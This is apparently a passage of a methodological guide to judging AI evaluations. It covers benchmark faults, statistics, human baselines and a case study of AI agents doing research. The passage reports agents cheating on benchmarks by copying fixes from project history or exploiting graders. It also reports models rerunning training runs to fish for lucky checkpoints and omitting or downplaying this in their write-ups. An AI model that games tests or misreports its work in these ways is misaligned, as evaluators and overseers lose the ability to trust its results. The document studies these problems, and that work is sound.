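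A repaired benchmark task can still contain leaks. In one task, Scale AI blocked the project history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Maintainers should therefore run agents on the repaired task and read what they do. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and it removes the later project history and blocks network access when it runs the test. Researchers have also released *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which they describe as cleaner and harder to game. A paper that reports a "SWE-Bench Pro" score should therefore give the versions of both the benchmark and the model.

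A sudden jump on a single benchmark is a useful warning sign for outsiders. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company's model gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training, without a similar gain on other tests. The model had learned to find the fixes in the project history.

### Wrong answer keys in other fields

Question-and-answer benchmarks have simpler answer keys, but these also contain errors. One check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many subjects, found errors in 6.49% of its questions. Errors at that rate matter much more when the best models score above 90% than when they score 60%.

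Difficult questions are harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of them without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, harmful errors affected about a quarter of the questions, and many of the 1,143 revisions must have been minor.

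*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults, such as a script that accepts "4" but not "4.00". The study found invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's school maths section that an earlier clean-up had missed. Several answer keys were calculated as if percentage growth added the same amount every year.

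Models' answers can show which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one of its models had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question school exam and none in two other exams. Most of the other rechecked questions were simply hard or relied on a picture. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to the answers of 114 models. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

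These methods can only flag questions for a person to check. If researchers changed the key whenever the models disagreed with it, they would be grading the models against the models' own answers. The methods will also miss a wrong answer in the key if most models agree with it.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far, covering 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks. It used an AI agent to inspect each task's instructions, environment and marking, and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in maths (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). Maths answers are often a single number, while medical and safety answers tend to need more judgement. Coding had a low share even though SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, is famous for its faults. It is famous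 for them partly because so many people have examined it.

### Agent tests that reward doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had faults in how they judged success and seven had faults in the tasks themselves. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of an airline test. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated how often the code was correct by 31 percentage points because it tried the code on too few kinds of input.

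BenchJack is an automated tool that looks for such weaknesses. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), simple exploits passed nearly every task on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Usually, a flaw in the benchmark's overall design exposed almost all of its tasks.

That result shows that agents could cheat, but not how often they do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues found confirmed cheating on 12.8% of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol had passed and on none of those GPT-6 Astra had passed. The benchmark's version also matters, because maintainers had already revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). When a benchmark is exploitable, it is worth reading the transcripts to see whether the agent cheated before rejecting its score.

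### How far to trust AI graders

Many of these audits relied on AI reviewers, and many benchmarks use an AI model to mark answers that a simple script can't. Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of 56 major faults reported by their AI reviewer. The people fully agreed with 73% of them and at least partly agreed with 91%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the reviewer found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had identified independently. If only 73% of the major faults it reported are real, the share of tasks with a major fault is closer to 19% than 25.7%, not counting faults it missed.

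Agreement figures can also look better than they are. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing runs as earned or unearned and agreed on 34 (87%). But both used one label for most runs, so chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. The AI judges matched the people on all 31 runs where the two had agreed on a finer, three-way label. That is encouraging, but it excludes the eight difficult runs where the two people disagreed.

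AI graders have known biases as well. Studies cited by Wang and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues found that graders can favour longer answers or answers in a certain position, and can be too generous when they have no correct answer to compare with. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers for evidence that a grader is accurate, consistent and hard to manipulate. If a paper offers none, a reader with access to the grader can test it on a few answers whose marks are obvious, such as an empty answer, a fluent but wrong one, and a correct one in an unusual format.

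### A check that an outsider can run

An outsider can estimate how much bad marking affects a score if the paper publishes the model's answers:

1. Draw a random sample of answers marked wrong and another of answers marked right.
2. Mix them together and remove the original marks, the answer key and the model's name.
3. Ask two people who know the subject to mark each answer from the question alone, and to say when a question has no fair answer.
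4. Compare their marks with the originals, and look closely at each difference before deciding who was right.
5. Apply the error rates to the full set and recompute the score.

The second sample is the one that people tend to forget. An auditor who checks only the failures can only raise the score.

Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%, and the reviewers re-mark 50 passes and 50 failures.

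| Original mark | Tasks | Re-marked | Marks that were wrong | Estimated correct answers in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 350 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 315 |
| Wrong | 150 | 50 | 15 (30%) | 45 |

The corrected score is (315 + 45) / 500, or 72%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way because the samples are small. The official 70% is within that margin, although about 80 of the 500 marks are probably wrong. The errors largely cancel for this model but might not for another, so a ranking could still be unreliable. If the reviewers find questions with no fair answer, they should leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were.

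For agents, reviewers should also read how each passing run reached its answer, because a copied fix looks perfect in the final answer. This check only shows whether the grading matches the task. METR found that maintainers might still not merge a correct fix.

### Private tests and interested auditors

Keeping the questions secret is a defence against leaks. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 276 tasks from private company code and 858 more that Scale AI holds back. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on those from private company code. Scale AI considers the second score more realistic. That may be right, but the private code could also be harder, or its tests less fair.

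Outsiders can't check whether the private tasks are broken, because they can't see them. OpenAI needed access to the public tasks to show that about 30% of them were broken. Scale AI built the private tasks by the same general method, so they may well have similar faults. A reasonable compromise is to keep most tasks private, publish a random sample, and let an independent auditor examine the rest. The benchmark's owner could also release old tasks as it replaces them.

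An auditor may have an interest in the result. OpenAI, for example, sells coding models and stood to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 on that test and between 64 and 84 on others. In June, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's agent running Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro the following month, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

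But other groups with different interests also found serious problems. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, had an AI judge re-mark runs on 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. By its count, the benchmark rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve was promoting a rival test. Cursor also has its own benchmark, but it reported that its own model gained the most from looking up answers. Scale AI had the most to lose, yet its researchers published the 73% figure for Fable 5. None of these audits would settle the matter alone, but together they make a strong case that the original SWE-Bench Pro scores were unreliable. Readers can trust an audit more when the auditors publish their verdict on each task, as Wang and colleagues did, because anyone who suspects bias can then check the verdicts.

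## Checking the statistics and the comparison with people

Even with sound questions and a correct answer key, a score depends partly on luck. The model might have done better or worse on other questions of the same kind, and it might answer the same questions differently if asked again. Most papers don't estimate how much luck affects the score. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. Readers can often make a basic estimate themselves from the score and the number of questions.

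### The margin of error on a score

The *standard error* of a score is the amount by which it would typically vary if the evaluators drew new sets of questions of the same kind. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the model's true pass rate in 95% of such evaluations.

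Suppose a model solves 18 of 30 problems. Its score is 60%, with a margin of error of about 17.5 points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be from 42% to 78%. A model that solves 75% of 500 problems has a margin of about 3.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent results, so it can mislead when there are few questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true pass rate is certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

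Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For 18 out of 30, it runs from 42% to 75%, which is close to what the simple formula gives. So the choice of formula matters most when a score is near 0% or 100%.

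Related questions can make the ordinary standard error too small. If a test asks ten questions about each of ten passages, a model that misreads one passage may get all ten questions about it wrong, so the test contains much less information than 100 unrelated questions would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for how much the answers within a group vary together. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading comprehension test, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, a similar test.

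GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that turns each school maths problem into a template with many variants. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and scored a small model on them. The scores had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time.

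Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are very few groups, because those groups are the only evidence of how much groups differ. Qiu suggests estimating the variation between groups from earlier results on the same benchmark. The problem is milder on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. A reader without question-level results can still work out the worst case by using the number of groups in the formula instead of the number of questions.

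### Comparing two models

Suppose models A and B take the same 500-question test, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 335 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 100 |

A scores 75% and B scores 72%. The 435 questions on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to show which model is better. A paired test therefore looks at the other 65, and asks whether a split of 40 to 25 is more lopsided than chance would usually produce:

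z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) ≈ 1.9

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96, and A's lead falls just short of that threshold. Two equally good models would produce a gap large enough to reach it, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

Treating the two scores as independent instead makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Combining their standard errors under that assumption gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference and a *z* of only 1.1.

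The paired test needs results for each question, which is a good reason for papers to publish them. With only the two totals, *z* could be as low as 0.9, if the models disagreed as often as possible, or as high as 3.9, if B solved nothing that A missed.

A *z* of 1.9 doesn't show that the models are equally good, either. The test may be too small to detect a difference. If two models disagree on 13% of questions, as these do, a test needs about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point lead. Miller gets a similar figure, about 1,000, from different assumptions.

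### Variation between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times under each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, because the hardware and software that run a model introduce tiny differences.

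Small differences can grow over a long task. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source files in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

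Running a model several times on each question reduces the random variation in its answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, giving each model ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, unlimited attempts would only reduce it to about 6.6.

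Training adds another source of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained three versions of a model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the paper tested. Running one finished model many times would not have revealed this variation, so a paper that claims a better training method should train several models with it.

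Scores also vary with the prompt and the graders. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that this variation is often larger than the differences between the models being compared.

### Claimed gains in mathematical reasoning

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the reported progress in small reasoning models could be noise. They ran nine models 20 times each on several maths tests, including the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. On the smaller tests, a model's score could vary by 5 to 15 points between random seeds. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware by up to 8.

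They then retested published models under standard conditions and averaged ten runs on the smallest tests. Many of these models were made by taking R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and training it further with reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding correct answers. The table shows four of the results, with the standard deviation of single runs after each average.

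| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. Of the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR showed clear improvements across the benchmarks.

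The verdict on STILL-3 may be a little harsh. One of the paper's charts compares the new models' average scores with the spread of the starting model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3's 6-point gain on the 2024 test is about 2.6 standard errors if run-to-run noise is the only uncertainty, so the model probably got better at those 30 problems. Its 1.7-point gain on the 2025 test is well within the noise, so the evidence for a general improvement in mathematical reasoning is still weak.

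Reinforcement learning often produced significant gains in models that hadn't already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. One such model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose from 51.7% to 73.5% on a 500-problem test. The study therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails. The retested models also had only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

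### Average, best and at-least-once scores

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. If its scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs would average about 36%, nearly as high as DeepScaleR's average of 37.0%. Readers should therefore check how many runs, prompts or training checkpoints the researchers tried.

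Choosing the best attempt is reasonable if the choice and the final score use different data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Picking the best of three runs by their scores on one set of flights reliably gave a program that did better on a million flights the agents never saw. But three runs weren't enough to rank the agents. With three runs for each combination of agent and model, the weaker combination came out ahead 28–44% of the time.

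The highest-scoring runs are also worth checking closely. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment, including the seven that scored highest, broke the rules about which data the program could use.

Pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, can be far above its average score. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

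You can't calculate the other two figures from the average alone. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

The share of problems a model solves at least once can also be noisier than its average score. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small model that made eight attempts at each problem in the 2026 AIME. Across three random seeds, its average score stayed between 33.3% and 35.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once ranged from 53.3% to 66.7%.

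### What to ask about a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of benchmarks had one. A reader should check who the people were, how many took part, and how much pay, time and training they got. The reader should also check which tools they could use and whether they got the same questions as the model.

"Human performance" can mean the performance of very different people. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, included 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. It reports each group's average age and says that each person whose answers passed the quality checks received $70. This is much more useful than a single unexplained "human" score, although groups of 12 are too small to measure modest differences reliably.

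The choice of which attempts to count can also change a baseline. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated how long people take to solve various problems. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and recorded 733 attempts, of which 67.5% succeeded. They based the estimates on only the successful attempts. If slower people were more likely to give up, the estimates are too short.

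Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with people on several benchmarks. For office tasks and household robotics, it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do such tasks, but people make mistakes in routine work too. The physicians in its medical comparison worked without search, which they would normally have.

The result of a comparison can also depend on which few questions it uses. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared an AI system with contestants on three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants averaged between 36.84 and 38.45 out of 100 on each problem. The AI averaged 24.88 on one and 67.04 on another, so a paper that used only one of these two problems could have found the AI either worse or better than the average contestant,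 depending on the problem. The AI and the contestants also worked under substantially different conditions.

People and models can't always be tested under identical conditions. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a game with a graphical display, while the models played a text version with the same instructions. That is a sensible compromise, though the display could still have made the game easier or harder for people.

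### When "better than experts" disappears

FrontierMath is a set of 300 very difficult maths questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on 23 of them, held to obtain a human baseline. About forty people, a mixture of subject experts and exceptional undergraduates, took part in eight teams. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet but not generative AI. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and other participants received $150.

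OpenAI's o4-mini-medium scored 22%, or five of the 23 questions, and the average team of mathematicians scored 19%, or about four and a half. The model's margin of error is about 17 points, so these scores don't show that it is better than the teams.

The teams also had disadvantages. None had an expert in all four of the advanced fields covered. They had less than 12 minutes a question, whereas those who answered a later survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite question. Together, the teams solved 35% of the questions, well above the model's score, but that figure unfairly favours the people because it gives them eight chances and the model one. Epoch AI put the fairest human score on these questions at around 20–30%, so the model's lead disappears, although the result doesn't show that the model was worse than the experts.

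The competition also favoured people in one way, because the organisers chose questions to suit the participants' backgrounds. On the full benchmark, no mathematician could match the range of a model's knowledge. o4-mini is also a 2025 model, so the result doesn't describe current AI. Epoch AI expected models to clearly overtake the human baseline by the end of that year.

### When "worse than experts" disappears

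Unequal conditions can also make AI look worse than people. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) points out this problem in earlier research, which had suggested that language models were less reliable than humans at processing sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, such as "the dog that the girl near the trees feeds is hungry". The people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models got the sentences with no examples.

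Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt that contained much less material than the human training, and the result reversed. The original scores may have been accurate, but they compared trained people with unprepared models. The new comparison is arguably not perfectly equal either, because a model has read far more text than any person. Still, the original results didn't support a claim that language models lacked the ability.

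### When a large difference is enough

Researchers sometimes reply that large effects don't need detailed statistics, and they are often right. In the hospital example from the first section, specialists diagnosed 80 of 100 cases and the model diagnosed 52. Even a test that wrongly treats those results as independent gives a *z* of about 4.4. Bjarnason and colleagues likewise calculate that one run of each agent may be enough to detect a 10-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified.

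A difference in scores is weak evidence unless it is large compared with the noise. On a 30-question test, a model that scores 60% has answered only three more questions correctly than one that scores 50%. If only the totals are available, that lead is less than one standard error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a change to a coding agent that seemed to raise its score on one task by 0.300. When the researchers repeated the runs, the agent scored 0.800 every time, with or without the change. Such false gains are especially likely when researchers pick out the biggest improvement from many tasks.

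A large difference also doesn't make an unfair comparison fair. The hospital's 28-point gap is too big to be luck, but the model had no medical references and its reasoning was switched off. Testing it on another thousand cases would only measure its performance in the same poor set-up more precisely.

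## Weighing conflicting evidence and stating a judgement

Studies that pass all the earlier checks can still disagree, and decision-makers need one answer from them, with an honest account of how certain that answer is. Intelligence analysts have the same problem, and American agencies have spent decades writing rules for it. Most of those rules apply to AI with little change, though the evidence that they improve judgement is weaker than their official status suggests.

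### Where the methods come from

In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed tying such phrases to numbers, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points.

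Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, worried about a different mistake, settling on an explanation early and then collecting support for it. His 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH). The analyst draws a grid with the plausible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. An item that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Heuer's example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

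In October 2002, a US national intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the underlying reports didn't support most of the estimate's main judgements. Analysts had assumed from the start that Iraq was hiding weapons, and much of the case on biological weapons relied on one informant, code-named Curveball, whom they hadn't been able to question.

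This failure and the attacks of September 2001 prompted Congress to pass a reform law in December 2004. The law created a Director of National Intelligence and required someone to be responsible for the quality of finished analysis. The director's office (ODNI) issued the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007.

### What Directive 203 requires

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the revised directive, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also has to meet nine "tradecraft standards":

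1. describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in the main judgements;
3. separate information from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. be relevant to the customer and address the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how the judgement has changed, or that it hasn't;
8. make accurate judgements;
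9. use visual material where it helps.

Several of these standards would improve papers about AI. Under the first, analysts consider how old a piece of information is, whether it still holds, and what motives or biases its source might have. Under the eighth, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI paper that ends by calling for more research without saying what its authors now believe would fail this standard.

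For likelihood, the directive provides a scale with two sets of words. It strongly encourages analysts to stick to one set.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
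| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

*Likelihood* is how probable a claim is, and *confidence* is how good the evidence behind that probability is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone asked about a match between two unknown football teams might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and one newspaper article could move them to 80%. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because many readers would take a phrase like "low confidence that it is very likely" to mean "perhaps".

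### A procedure for evidence about AI

Heuer's grid and the directive's standards can be combined into seven steps:

1. Frame a question that events could answer, naming the kind of system, the task, the conditions, the date and the pass mark.
2. List the evidence, with who produced it and what they stood to gain.
3. Mark which way each flaw pushes the result.
4. Write down rival hypotheses and compare each item of evidence with all of them.
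5. Name the assumptions that the answer depends on.
6. State the likelihood, and then the confidence in a separate sentence.
7. Say what would change the judgement.

The third step matters most for AI because some flaws in this literature lead to overestimates of AI progress and others to underestimates. The table shows which error each common flaw usually causes.

| Flaw | Usual effect on how able AI looks | Main exception |
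|---|---|---|
| Old or small model | Too weak | The claim is only about that model |
| Reasoning or tools off, or a basic scaffold | Too weak | Real users will work the same way |
| Model restricted, or holding back | Too weak | The claim is about the restricted product |
| Tests that reject good answers | Too weak | The model remembers the expected answer |
| Comparison with a human success picked afterwards | Too weak | The human failures count too |
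| Leaked questions or lax scoring | Too strong | The evaluators have removed the affected tasks |
| Best of several runs reported | Too strong | Users can also tell which run is best |
| Neat, checkable tasks standing in for messy work | Too strong | The work itself is neat and checkable |
| Workers' own estimates of time saved | Too strong | Records of the work confirm them |
| Unequal conditions for people and models | Either way | |

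The analyst should weigh the entries on each side by size rather than count them, since one large flaw can outweigh five small ones. Where someone has measured a flaw's effect, the analyst should use that measurement. For example, in Cursor's experiment on SWE-Bench Pro, looking up answers had an effect of about 14 points for one model.

A flaw can also make a result more convincing. If a model saw the answers in training and still failed, the failure is stronger evidence of weakness than failing a test it hadn't seen. Results need the most care when the flaw biases them toward the conclusion, such as when an old model fails a test or a model passes a leaked one.

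### Field experiments and people's own estimates

Benchmarks test what a model does alone on a set task. Company records show how people use AI but not what would have happened without it. A field experiment can show this by randomly assigning some real work to people with AI and some to people without it.

METR ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

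This was good evidence about those programmers and those tools, but weak evidence for the headline that AI slows programmers down, because people who know a large project very well need less help than most, and the models are now old.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Those who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But by then some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, which probably removed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably helping more than it had a year earlier, but that the data couldn't show how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

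The finding about people's own estimates may remain valid longer than the finding about speed. The programmers in the first trial were wrong about the direction of the effect even after finishing the work. That is a reason to discount surveys in which staff say how much faster AI makes them, though one trial of sixteen people isn't enough to determine how much to discount them.

### A worked case: AI agents doing AI research

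Three published results seem to conflict on how far AI agents can do AI research unaided in late 2026. In October, two models achieved 15% and 2% of the gain from a method that people had invented. In the summer, experts rejected both papers that agents had written on open research questions. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work.

The question is too vague for any result to answer. A better question is whether the best agent publicly available as of early December 2026, given an open problem in machine learning, six days and a few thousand dollars, could write a paper that experts on that problem would accept at a leading conference. It would have to succeed at least half the time, without human help.

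*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can make a discovery that people have already made but the model hasn't seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training a model on its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics chips, with no internet access, to find a new training technique that beat a strong existing one.

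GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out gains outside the task's scope. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which they treat as no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs so that lucky variation would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all.

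Two flaws make the agents look weaker than they are. First, the evaluators picked SDPO, a human success, after the fact. Most human research teams given the same time and chips wouldn't have invented it either, and a fair human baseline would include the teams that tried something and failed. Second, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Unless Epoch AI had an unrestricted version, the 2% may partly reflect that restriction.

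Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up. Neither fully matched the original. The probable leak makes their failure more informative, because it suggests that carrying out an idea is still difficult for agents even when they don't have to come up with it.

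Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave them to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget for experiments.

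The authors scored the papers 2 and 1, where 1 is "strong reject" and 6 is "strong accept". They thought the agent's first ideas were reasonable and much like their own. But the agent dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then wrote up negative results. In the personas project, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

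The engineering went much better. The agent debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and prepared complete papers. During this work, people helped only with matters such as credentials and a bug in the scaffold. The team had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand. Eleven answered a question about whether the agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, and nine of them expected it would. The group's median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

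The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own company's scaffold had many of the same problems, so the original scaffold probably wasn't the main cause.

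Anthropic's estimate uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No measured area had reached AL5.

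Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The share of work led by Claude could also rise without Claude doing anything harder if agents take on many small jobs that nobody would have done before, depending on how the index weights those jobs.

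Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a high figure makes its product look good. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company published the estimate days after its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown. A high figure also supports that call. But a company that fears regulation has a reason to keep the figure low.

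### Why the three figures don't conflict

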